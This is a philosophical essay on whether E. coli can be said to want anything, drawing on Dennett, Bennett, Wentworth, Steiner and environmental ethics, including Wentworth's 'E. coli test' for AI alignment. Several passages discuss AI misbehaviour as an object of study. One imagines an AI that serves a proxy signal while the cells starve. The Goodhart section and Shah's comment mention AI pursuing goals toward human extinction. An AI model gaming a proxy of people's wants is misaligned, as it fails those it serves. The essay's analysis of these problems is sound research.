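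E. coli's behaviour also contains patterns that a perfect physicist could miss. After 10,000 steps, the cell on the line was about 5,000 units nearer the food, and an astronomical number of different sequences of runs and tumbles would have brought it there. Dennett says that we can describe the patterns he has in mind in human behaviour only by taking the intentional stance. But we can describe the cell's pattern without it, by saying that the cell drifts toward the food at half a unit per step. His argument shows that there are facts about E. coli above the level of physics, but not that any of them are facts about wants.

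### Patterns as shorter descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is really there. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars down the picture. He added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. The bars are obvious in the cleanest picture and invisible in the noisiest.

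Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are visible, a shorter message will do, such as "five black bars, except for the following dots". Dennett calls a pattern real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If noise has changed a quarter of the dots, listing those 225 dots by number would take about 10 bits each, which is more in total than sending the whole picture. But an efficient code needs only about 900 × H(0.25) = 730 bits, where H is the measure of uncertainty we used for the cell's tumbles, so the bars are still a real pattern. If noise has changed half the dots, H is 1 and the code needs all 900 bits.

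We can apply the test to the amino acids that attract E. coli. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, 7 of 19 amino acids counted as attractants. There are 50,388 ways to choose 7 from 19, so it takes about 15.6 bits to say which 7. If we already know which amino acids the cell eats, we can say "the ones it eats, with two exceptions". There are 171 ways to choose the exceptions, so this takes 7.4 bits. Both figures leave out the few bits needed to give the numbers 7 and 2. Assuming that the cell goes after food therefore cuts the description by about half.

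For *Bacillus subtilis*, the same assumption was wrong for 10 of the 19. Listing those ten takes 16.5 bits, the most that any list of this kind could need, so the assumption saves nothing. "It swims toward the amino acids it eats" is therefore a real pattern in *E. coli* but not in *B. subtilis*, however convenient we may find the description for both.

Suñé and Martínez base their own criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other data as input. We have just estimated something close to this, with the list of foods as the input.

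### Jones and Brown

More than one pattern can pass Dennett's test. Suppose Jones sees a pattern of bars with a lot of noise and bets on the next dot accordingly. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each bet. Brown may say that his pattern is more real, but both make money, and Jones can point to his winnings. For E. coli, Jones would be the biologist who bets that the cell goes after food, and Brown would be the one who has measured its response to every chemical.

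Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, separates an objective part of Dennett's view from a practical part. Whether a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact, but which compression is best also depends on how much detail we can do without and how much effort we can put in.

One common rule for choosing a model is to add its length to the length of the corrections it needs, and to prefer the smallest total. Gładziejewski illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each wrong digit. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the model and 10 for corrections. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 and 2, and copying out the whole string takes 16. The second model has the smallest total, 10 bits. But repeating "01101110" twice, which is not among his three candidates, reproduces the string exactly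 with 8 bits. The rule can only find the best of the models compared, just as comparing 11 goals for E. coli's metabolism can only find the best of those 11.

Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. They attribute partly different beliefs and desires to her and sometimes predict different things, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his interpretation. Dennett's more radical claim is that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. If she does kill herself, as Brown predicted, Jones can count this as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

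Jones and Brown make different predictions but are equally good overall. This goes beyond the tie between the confident cell and the unsure cell, which always behaved identically.

Dennett therefore supports much of what Steiner told Wentworth. He says the choice between such patterns is "up to the observer", who makes it on practical grounds. If even Ella has no single correct set of wants, we can hardly insist on one for E. coli. Ten years earlier he had said that what someone really believes is whatever they believe under the most predictive interpretation, a rule that is harder to apply when several interpretations predict equally well.

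Dennett claims more reality for wants and beliefs than Steiner does. Steiner stressed that ascribing them is convenient, whereas Dennett says the patterns this picks out would be there even if nobody found them. He considers beliefs "quite real enough to call real" as long as talk of beliefs predicts as well as it does. By contrast, he says, people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but not by betting on them. Dennett also thinks the intentional stance predicts people very reliably, but he was thinking of cases like someone ducking when you throw a brick at them, whereas Steiner was thinking of the exact words a person will type.

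Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, urge biologists to treat cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". They think biologists have been too cautious in allowing such talk only as a teaching metaphor, and that this caution keeps them from exploring promising hypotheses. In their view, a single cell aims to keep its own condition steady, has little memory or anticipation, and has no insight into its own talents. E. coli, with its memory of about four seconds, fits this description well. But by Dennett's own test, talking about a cell's agenda is justified only where it lets us predict something with less effort than we otherwise could.

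### Is every pattern real?

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. We can describe any set of data as any pattern we like plus noise, which is whatever the pattern leaves over. For example, E. coli's swimming fits "it avoids food" if we accept enough noise. McAllister thinks any limit on the noise would be our own convention, and that a convention can't determine what exists.

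He also objects that how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else is going on. A cause may keep operating in the same way while other causes change the data, until a pattern that corresponds to nothing compresses the data better. Similarly, in a dish where the only attractant is methyl-aspartate, "E. coli swims toward food" no longer helps us predict anything, though the cell's machinery hasn't changed.

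McAllister argues instead that every component of the data has some cause, so what is noise in one study may be evidence in another. Astronomers used to ignore the marks that ozone in the earth's atmosphere left in their measurements of starlight. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those marks to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

His example of the changed surroundings shows that we should say where a pattern holds. Going after food is a real pattern in how E. coli responds to the amino acids Yang and colleagues tested, but not in everything it does. But I don't think Dennett's threshold is as arbitrary as McAllister suggests. A description longer than the data saves nobody any effort, whatever their purposes. And even if "it seeks food" and "it avoids food" are both real patterns, someone who bets on the first will do better. McAllister can accept this, since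 he lets scientists choose among patterns for practical reasons.

James Ladyman and Don Ross made the test stricter instead. As McAllister reads them, a pattern is real only if no other pattern encodes the data more economically, which leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data. He objects that they give no reason to expect only one. In his example, the earth's rotation, uneven gravity, tides and winds each leave a different pattern in the height of the sea surface.

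Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021) argues that how data scientists work undermines Dennett's reason for treating a simple model as a compressed version of the data. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Millhouse does not consider compressibility sufficient by itself. He proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is real, a short program should translate the system's physical states into the states of the model.

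Millhouse's test would exclude many far-fetched readings. To read a pot of boiling water as a game of chess, we would need an enormous table matching bubbles to moves. But a short rule is enough to read low CheA activity as "food ahead", and the same rule works for "the concentration is rising", so the test gives no reason to prefer one of these readings over the other. In the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview about a new book on Dennett's idea, Millhouse says that we can learn about reality from simplified models and need not treat them as useful fictions. That seems right, but we may learn about the same system from several models at once.

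### When no single mechanism will do

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who largely agreed with Dennett, wanted a stricter rule for when we may speak of wants. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asks why we shouldn't always prefer a chemical explanation of behaviour, since chemistry is more general and more basic. He doesn't think it is enough to say that we may adopt whatever stance we like, because that would let us say that a thermostat has wants.

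Bennett's answer is that wants can group behaviours that chemistry can't. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single mechanism accounts for all these behaviours and nothing else. Someone who knows the animal wants food can still predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow. Bennett allows explanation by wants only where it unites behaviours in this way, a requirement he calls the unity condition.

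He describes a sea creature that fails it. Whenever it detects a trace of "chemical C" in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them toward its mouth. One stimulus produces one movement, and a want for food adds nothing. For a want to be justified, the situations in which the animal acts should have nothing simpler in common than that it can get food in them. The movements it makes should likewise have nothing simpler in common than that they tend to bring it food. (To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that merely resemble ones with food in them.)

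E. coli's swimming is uncomfortably similar to the tentacle example. Aspartate, galactose and oxygen are very different stimuli, but they all affect swimming through CheA. The single rule that the cell tumbles less when CheA becomes less active covers every case. "Food" also describes the stimuli less accurately than a list of what the receptors detect, since the cell is attracted to methyl-aspartate, which it can't use as food, but not to glutamine, which it can.

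The rest of the cell comes closer to meeting the unity condition. When lactose is available and glucose is not, a repressor protein comes off the DNA and the cell makes enzymes for using lactose. When nitrogen is scarce, a different set of proteins switches on genes for obtaining more of it. When iron is scarce, another regulator lets the cell make and release a small molecule that captures iron. None of these responses depends on CheA, and no single regulator controls them all, but they all get the cell something it needs for growth and is short of. The condition therefore gives some support to the claim that the cell wants to grow, but none to the claim that it wants sugar.

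One could reply that this is only a collection of fixed triggers, which natural selection has brought together because they all help the cell to multiply. Bennett thinks that whether an animal has wants depends on how it would behave in actual and possible surroundings, not on such a history. He points out that people attributed wants to animals long before anyone thought of evolution. If he is right, we should ask whether E. coli still grows "somehow" when we block its usual route.

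Bennett treats unity as a matter of degree, and E. coli seems to have a little of it. In 2002, Daniel Segrè, Dennis Vitkup and George Church examined an E. coli mutant that lacked an important enzyme, pyruvate kinase. The mutant sent its chemistry along other routes and kept growing. But its reaction rates were closer to those predicted by assuming the smallest possible change from a normal cell than to those predicted by assuming the fastest possible growth. An animal that responded this way to a blocked path would get around the block but stay as close as possible to its old route, even when there was a better one.

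### Summaries that predict themselves

Wentworth had a different answer to Steiner's point that many models fit. He agreed that every summary discards information, but he didn't think we should judge summaries only by how much they discard and how well they predict. Some are closed, meaning the quantities they keep are enough to predict one another.

His example was a fluid. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace 2024) uses the same example. A sealed box a few centimetres across contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and it takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers to give all their positions and velocities. The equations of fluid dynamics replace these with a few quantities that vary smoothly from place to place, such as density. If we know the density and momentum in each small region, and some general properties of the fluid, we can predict the density and momentum a moment later.

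With a different list, the quantities are no longer enough to predict their own future values. If we also track how lopsided the distribution of particle speeds is in each region, we need still finer statistics to predict the lopsidedness. If we stop tracking some regions, we can no longer predict their neighbours. Density and momentum therefore stand out from similar summaries, regardless of anyone's taste. Wentworth expected the description of a human as an agent with wants to stand out in the same way, with few similar descriptions working as well.

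Wallace also argues against treating every higher-level description as a mere convenience. If fluids are only a convenient way of talking about atoms, then atoms are only a convenient way of talking about something more fundamental, and so are scientists and their instruments. But he notes that physicists have derived the equations for fluids from the motions of atoms, while reductions of other sciences to physics are incomplete at best. Nobody has derived a human's wants this way, so for wants Wentworth was relying on an expectation.

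### A person and a phone

Steiner raised his objection about levels before Wentworth brought up closure. Suppose we had the right way to model humans as agents. That model would also do surprisingly well at predicting a person together with her phone, or a person described at a slightly lower or higher level of abstraction. So if we searched the world for things the model fits, we would find too many. He added that it would be simple but wrong to pick whichever the model predicted best.

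He didn't explain why, but the phone suggests a reason. Someone whose phone wakes her up and gives her directions may be easier to predict together with the phone than alone. If we picked whatever was most predictable, we would then have to say that the agent is the pair, and that one of its wants is to keep its battery charged. The same problem arises with E. coli, because a colony spreading through a soft gel advances at a fairly steady rate while each of its cells wanders. We would have to say that the colony has the wants, rather than the cell.

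Closure doesn't obviously solve this. We can use it to choose which quantities to follow once we have decided what to describe, but adding something to the system may well make the description more nearly closed. For example, a person's next action depends on what her phone shows her, so a description that includes the phone leaves out less of what affects her behavior.

### What a closed summary of E. coli would keep

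We can look for closed summaries in a large population of the invented cells on the line. Suppose 100 of them are at the same point. If all are heading toward the food, on average 97.5 take their next step toward it and 2.5 turn back, so the group's average position moves 0.95 units nearer. If all are heading away, on average only 7.5 turn around, and the group's average position moves 0.85 units farther off. To predict where the cells will be next, we therefore need to know how many at each point are heading each way, not just the total there. Those two numbers at every point determine the average numbers one step later.

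After 50 steps, less than 1% of any initial difference in headings remains, and about three quarters of the cells are heading toward the food however they started. So if we look only occasionally, and at distances much longer than a run, we can go back to one number at each point, the number of cells there, which is nearly enough to predict the later numbers. Only a few summaries are closed, as Wentworth would expect. Which of them we need depends on what we want to predict, and this fits Steiner's view.

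Biologists have had a summary of this kind for real bacteria for more than fifty years. In 1971, Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel described a band of swimming bacteria by the density of cells, n, and the concentration of attractant, c. In one dimension, their equations are

∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x² − χ ∂/∂x (n ∂(ln c)/∂x)

∂c/∂t = −k·n

D describes how fast the cells spread at random, χ how strongly they drift up the gradient, and k how fast each cell consumes the attractant. Density and concentration can each be used to predict the other, as density and momentum can in a fluid. The model has no term for a want. One could call χ the strength of the cells' desire for the attractant, but it would still only be a measure of how fast they drift.

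"Food" is missing too. With methyl-aspartate, we keep the drift and set k to zero. To predict a colony over several hours, we also have to include growth, which depends on nutrients. In the gels where a little aspartate guided the cells while glucose fed them, we have to track both chemicals. A model in which the cells go where the food is combines attractant and nutrient, which a closed summary has to keep separate, so it works only where the two are the same chemical or occur together.

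Describing E. coli as having a want works better for part of its metabolism. Towbin and colleagues assumed that the cell grows as fast as it can, and could then predict some of its enzyme levels on lactose without tracking the cyclic AMP that controls them. The assumption replaced a detail of the cell's chemistry, as a good summary should. It failed on some other foods, such as glycerol, and for those we have to include the details of regulation.

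### What any observer would find

After 2019, Wentworth developed his idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which only a small part of the information about most systems matters far away from them. Very different observers should therefore settle on much the same summaries. In 2023, Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner reviewed this work and found that several of its central claims still lacked proofs.

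*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, has since supplied some of the proofs. They consider two observers who make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different hidden variables, and ask when one observer's variable must be a function of the other's. Suppose the data come in two parts. A hidden variable is natural if we can work out its value from either part alone and, once we know its value, learning one part doesn't help us predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if both observers' variables are natural, each variable determines the other, and that this holds approximately when the two conditions hold approximately.

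Suppose my variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and yours can be read from either part. Once we know the value of mine, the two parts are independent, so we could not read yours from each of them unless mine already determined it.

E. coli has several motors, and all of them respond to phosphorylated CheY. Suppose nothing else coordinates them, and the level of phosphorylated CheY stays steady long enough for us to work it out by watching any one motor. That level is then a natural variable, and every observer who explains the motors with a natural variable will arrive at it or at something equivalent. This counts in Wentworth's favour. But the theorem treats two variables as equivalent whenever each can be calculated from the other, so it gives us no reason to choose between calling the variable a phosphate level and calling it the cell's confidence that it is going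 the wrong way.

We can also use it to look for wants. Suppose we watch a cell for two long periods under the same conditions. We can work out its tumble rates from either period, and once we know them, we can learn almost nothing more about the second period from the first. The cell's policy is therefore roughly a natural variable. But if wanting food and wanting the receptor signal would produce the same policy, a want for food is not a natural variable, because we can't work out from either period which of the two wants the cell has.

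Wentworth would also look inside the cell. When carbon is scarce, cyclic AMP rises, and the cell makes more flagella and more enzymes for taking up carbon sources. Both changes carry information about the same internal signal, so different observers might well agree on a variable that rises as the cell runs short of carbon, and it would be natural to call that variable hunger. But by Bennett's condition, finding a single mechanism behind both changes makes a want less necessary to explain them. The best evidence we found for a want was that the cell also obtains nitrogen and iron by separate mechanisms, but the more separate those mechanisms are, the less likely we are to find one natural variable behind them all.

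## What depends on the answer?

A cell swims the same way whatever we say it wants, so a biologist can often leave the question open, but someone who has to act on the cell's wants can't. Wentworth imagined an AI that had to satisfy them, because he thought it would face the same problem with people. Some moral philosophers also need an answer, since they hold that we owe something to every living thing that has a good of its own.

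### From the cell to people

*The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* (Wentworth [johnswentworth], 2018) describes alignment as the problem of defining and then serving the values of things that have limited computing power and are inconsistent. Both people and bacteria fit that description, so a method that fails for E. coli is suspect for people too. We may also overlook a gap in the method when we apply it to people, because we already know roughly what they want and fill the gap ourselves.

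If a method fails on E. coli, it doesn't work on everything that is limited and inconsistent. But it might still work on people because of something people have and cells lack. Several commenters on the post proposed something of this kind.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the objection about wiser versions of ourselves. A person can choose from a menu of such versions, and the one she picks can choose from the next menu, but we have no way to start this process with a cell. Christiano accepted that the process might run out of obvious improvements or end somewhere crazy, but we can learn little from E. coli about whether it would.

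Wentworth conceded that E. coli is useless for judging this method directly, but replied that if we lack the tools to think about a single cell's values, we presumably also lack the tools to tell whether such a process ends with anything like human values. That is a fair worry if a person's values are fixed before the process starts, since we would then need some other way to check whether it had reached them. If her values are instead defined as whatever the process ends with, they may depend on the order of the menus. If she becomes more patient first, she may turn down the bolder self that she would have picked had it come earlier, and she will have approved of every step either way.

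Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that people can answer an AI's questions. Wentworth thought a cell could do so too, by swimming up one of two channels on a tiny chip. If we put aspartate in one channel and its decoy, methyl-aspartate, in the other, the cell's choice would show which chemical affects its receptors more, but not whether it wants food or the receptor signal. A person can tell us whether she would take a drug that made her feel well fed while she starved. Another commenter objected that people's answers are mostly rationalisations. Shah replied that they still contain useful information. That seems enough to separate people from E. coli here.

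One reader tried to pass the test with a plan to catalogue what each of E. coli's proteins does, keep the effects that ten or so different proteins produce, and chart how these effects cause one another. Conditions with many causes and few effects would be the most likely ultimate goals. Growth might qualify, but so might warming the water, because much of the cell's chemistry gives off heat and that heat has few other effects. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem with the bacterium that excreted pyruvate, where a side effect looked like a goal.

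The commenter mako yass wanted the function from systems to desires to return no result for bacteria, and added that imagining a result might lead us further from understanding the function. If that is right, a method that returns nothing for the cells passes the test, but we would still need to know why it returns nothing for them and something for us. If it returns nothing because several sets of wants fit the cells equally well, it may return nothing for people either, since Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards also applies to people. If it returns nothing because cells can't reflect, we are relying on human reflection, as Christiano does.

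### Choosing how to be modelled

Steiner concluded that an AI can learn what people want without finding their one true set of values, because they have no such set. In his example, an AI has to learn that you want to eat a strawberry. To represent that want, it has to model the strawberry, and everything else that matters to you, in terms of what people want and can do. Training it to predict the world as well as possible and then adding a rule that you are an agent with desires may fail, because its best model of the strawberry might be in terms of molecules, while you want something you can get hold of and eat.

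Steiner argued that training for prediction alone can't produce this model. He thinks a model loses accuracy by including wants, so an AI trained only for accuracy would drop them. He also doubted that rewarding efficiency would single out the right model, because the psychological models people use have changed over history. The AI therefore needs information from people about how they understand one another.

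In a later series of posts, Steiner applied this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop tracking what we want once we optimise for it. A school that aims only at test scores may end up teaching just the questions on the test. The usual fear is that an AI will do the same with its estimate of our true values. He replied that there are no true values for the estimate to miss. To infer wants from a human body, we have to decide which atoms belong to the person and what to do when she says different things on different days. We can only compare reasonable models of her wants with one another, and problems arise where those models differ.

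How to serve E. coli depends on which wants we attribute to it. Suppose an AI assumes that the cells want CheA to be less active than it is at rest, and uses methyl-aspartate, an attractant they cannot eat, to keep it that way. The cells would adapt to any fixed concentration by adding methyl groups to their receptors, so the AI would have to keep raising it. If it started at one micromolar and doubled the concentration every minute, each litre of water would hold about 150 grams after 20 minutes, though the receptors would probably have stopped responding by then. If the cells want food instead, the AI would have failed them, because they would have been starving the whole time. A little aspartate would have served them under either assumption, since it is both an attractant and a food.

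Steiner gives the example of ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that chose meals by their average score would serve this one over a meal that all ten models rated at 9. Averaging makes sense if one model is true and we don't know which. Steiner thinks none of them is true, so he would rather give more weight to the low scores, which keeps the AI in circumstances where the models roughly agree.

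People also have preferences about how to combine the models, which Steiner calls meta-preferences. He likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but he doesn't want an AI to conclude that he should stay at home eating sugar. An AI can learn this preference from him, but E. coli has no view about how we should model it.

The method is circular, because an AI has to model people somehow before it can learn how they want it to model them, and the model it ends with may depend on the one it starts with. Steiner accepts this, and points out that we are already making a choice of this kind when we have the AI learn from humans rather than from the evolution that produced them. Wentworth made the same choice for E. coli when he told his readers to serve the cells' frozen-in values instead of reproduction.

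Even if there is no fact about what people want, there can be a fact about whether an AI is serving them, so there is still a problem to solve. An AI that poisons E. coli cells fails them whether they want food, growth or survival. The question has no answer only when reasonable models of what they want give different answers. But we have to exclude the model in which the cell wants to avoid food and is very bad at it, which fits its swimming just as well as a model in which it wants food. People can reject a model like that for themselves, but we have to reject it on behalf of E. coli.

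If people can say how they want to be modelled, Steiner's approach doesn't need a goal that is objective or unique. Wentworth hoped to infer a system's wants from its structure without asking it, so he needed a goal that was objective and close to unique.

### Will it pursue the same goal somewhere new?

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post that applies Dennett's idea to AI. The post proposes that we stop debating whether an AI system "is" an agent and ask how well we can predict it by treating it as one. Shah mostly agreed, but said this can't be the foundation of the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. That argument depends on the claim that a system will do something it has never done before, such as cause human extinction. Even if a goal fits the system's behaviour so far very well, that doesn't explain why the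 system would pursue the goal in new circumstances.

jbkjr answered that we could require the description to predict behaviour in new circumstances too. To build one that does, we would have to make further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah agreed with this.

The assumption that E. coli grows as fast as it can held on lactose but failed on glycerol, and Towbin and colleagues had to look at gene regulation to explain why. So even if everyone agreed that E. coli has only one goal, we would still need to know something about its mechanism before using that goal to predict its behavior in new conditions.

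A person instructing an AI has a similar problem. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans could not have imagined, and that human concepts would fit those options awkwardly at best. Similarly, E. coli's receptors evolved to respond to aspartate, and nothing about them determines whether a synthetic relative of aspartate that can't feed the cell should count.

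### Interests without feeling

A being has moral standing if we owe it something for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes that the question of moral standing arises for any living thing, such as a tree, and even for mountains. Peter Singer and others hold that only beings that can feel have interests. In their view, we can't wrong a stone by kicking it, because nothing we do to it affects its welfare.

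Being alive doesn't make a thing able to feel. *What is sentience?* classes plants, and arguably the simplest animals, as living objects, which metabolise and can die, but there is nothing it feels like to be one. If E. coli belongs with them, it has no interests on Singer's view, even if we establish that it wants sugar. On that view, whether the cell has interests depends on whether it feels anything, and we can't learn that from a theory that predicts its behaviour from its goals.

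Kenneth Goodpaster rejected this test in 1978, arguing against Singer and William Frankena that an environmental ethics should rest on life instead of sentience (Felipe 2006, *Da considerabilidade moral dos seres vivos*). Part of his case was that pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals avoid threats to their lives, so it would be odd to care about pleasure and pain but not about the lives they protect. This isn't very convincing, because a thing can matter for reasons unrelated to why it evolved. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to offspring, but a couple who use contraception can still have good reason to value it.

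Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) developed the view more fully. He called each organism a teleological centre of life, meaning that its activities work together to keep it alive and let it reproduce. We can therefore say what is good for it without supposing that it cares, and Taylor thought this made sense even for single-celled protozoa. He thought that an organism's having a good creates a duty only if we also regard the organism as having worth of its own.

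Taylor's argument requires an organism's good to be objective. If it were only a convenient way of describing the organism, we could get rid of a duty by describing the organism differently. An organism can have moral standing without a unique good, because a cell would have standing whether its good was survival or reproduction. But to know what we owe the cell, we would need its good to be close to unique. For example, if an E. coli cell is about to burst and release its toxin, preventing this would save the cell but might harm its relatives, and the cell's selected functions seem to favour the relatives.

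### Does a corkscrew have interests too?

The philosopher John Basl attacked the view in an unusual way in 2019. According to Dunnington's review of his book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl first defends the claim that unfeeling organisms have a welfare. He rejects theories that make welfare depend on conscious states. He argues that the only plausible way to say what is good for a weed is to appeal to its ends, and that it has ends because natural selection favoured its ancestors for surviving and reproducing.

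People select corkscrews for opening bottles. If selection gives a thing ends, and ends give it a welfare, then rust is bad for a corkscrew in the same sense that weedkiller is bad for a weed. Anyone who thinks having a welfare is enough for moral standing must then grant that standing to corkscrews. A defender of organisms could say that only natural selection counts, but Basl replies that organisms would then have no ends if God had designed them, which is an odd thing for that defender to accept.

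Basl concludes that corkscrews and weeds both have a welfare, but that this gives neither of them moral standing. If he is right, E. coli could have an objective and even unique good, and we might still owe it nothing.

One strain of E. coli has already made it harder to distinguish organisms from artefacts. In 2019, researchers in Cambridge reported that they had replaced its entire genome with synthetic DNA. Basl (2012) argues that environmental ethicists must clarify the distinction because some organisms are also artefacts. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, find no grounds for denying that such organisms have a good of their own, and accept that ordinary artefacts must then have one too.

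A defender of Taylor could appeal to self-maintenance instead of selection. A corkscrew doesn't rebuild itself, so it would have no good. Dunnington lists denying that ends come from selection as one reply still open to Basl's opponents. But a good based on self-maintenance is much vaguer, because we can't infer from a cell's need to keep going whether aspartate or glutamine is better for it, and would have to feed it each of them to find out.

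### Can a convenient description create a duty?

By Dennett's standard, a thermostat truly wants the room at 20 degrees, yet nobody thinks we wrong it by opening a window. So a want that we ascribe because it helps us predict a thing's behavior can't be enough to give us a duty to that thing.

Describing an animal as if it had wants can still help us decide what to do once we have a duty to it for some other reason. A dog can suffer, so we owe her some consideration, and we might decide what to do for her by treating her as wanting to go outside. If another model, on which she wants company, fits her behaviour equally well, we can take her for a walk. The models needn't agree on what she wants, because we can look for an action that suits every good one.

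Philosophers have applied the same interpretive method to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that, under this method, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires without being conscious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs and desires in a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

If E. coli does have standing, we also have to say how much each cell counts. *Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo 2022) considers whether we might owe different things to beings that can reason, beings that can feel and beings that are merely alive. Lancaster University's *IPP 503*, a course in environmental ethics, distinguishes systems that give equal weight to everything that counts from those in which sentience or intelligence adds to a being's worth. Even systems of the second kind have trouble with bacteria, because there are so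 many. Doctors have traditionally diagnosed a bladder infection, which E. coli usually causes, when a millilitre of urine contains at least 100,000 bacteria. At that concentration, 300 millilitres contains 30 million. If each cell counted for only a ten-millionth as much as the patient, together they would count for three times as much as her, and it would seem wrong to give her an antibiotic. Taylor, who denied that humans are worth more than other organisms, could still allow the treatment, because he held that people may kill organisms that endanger them.
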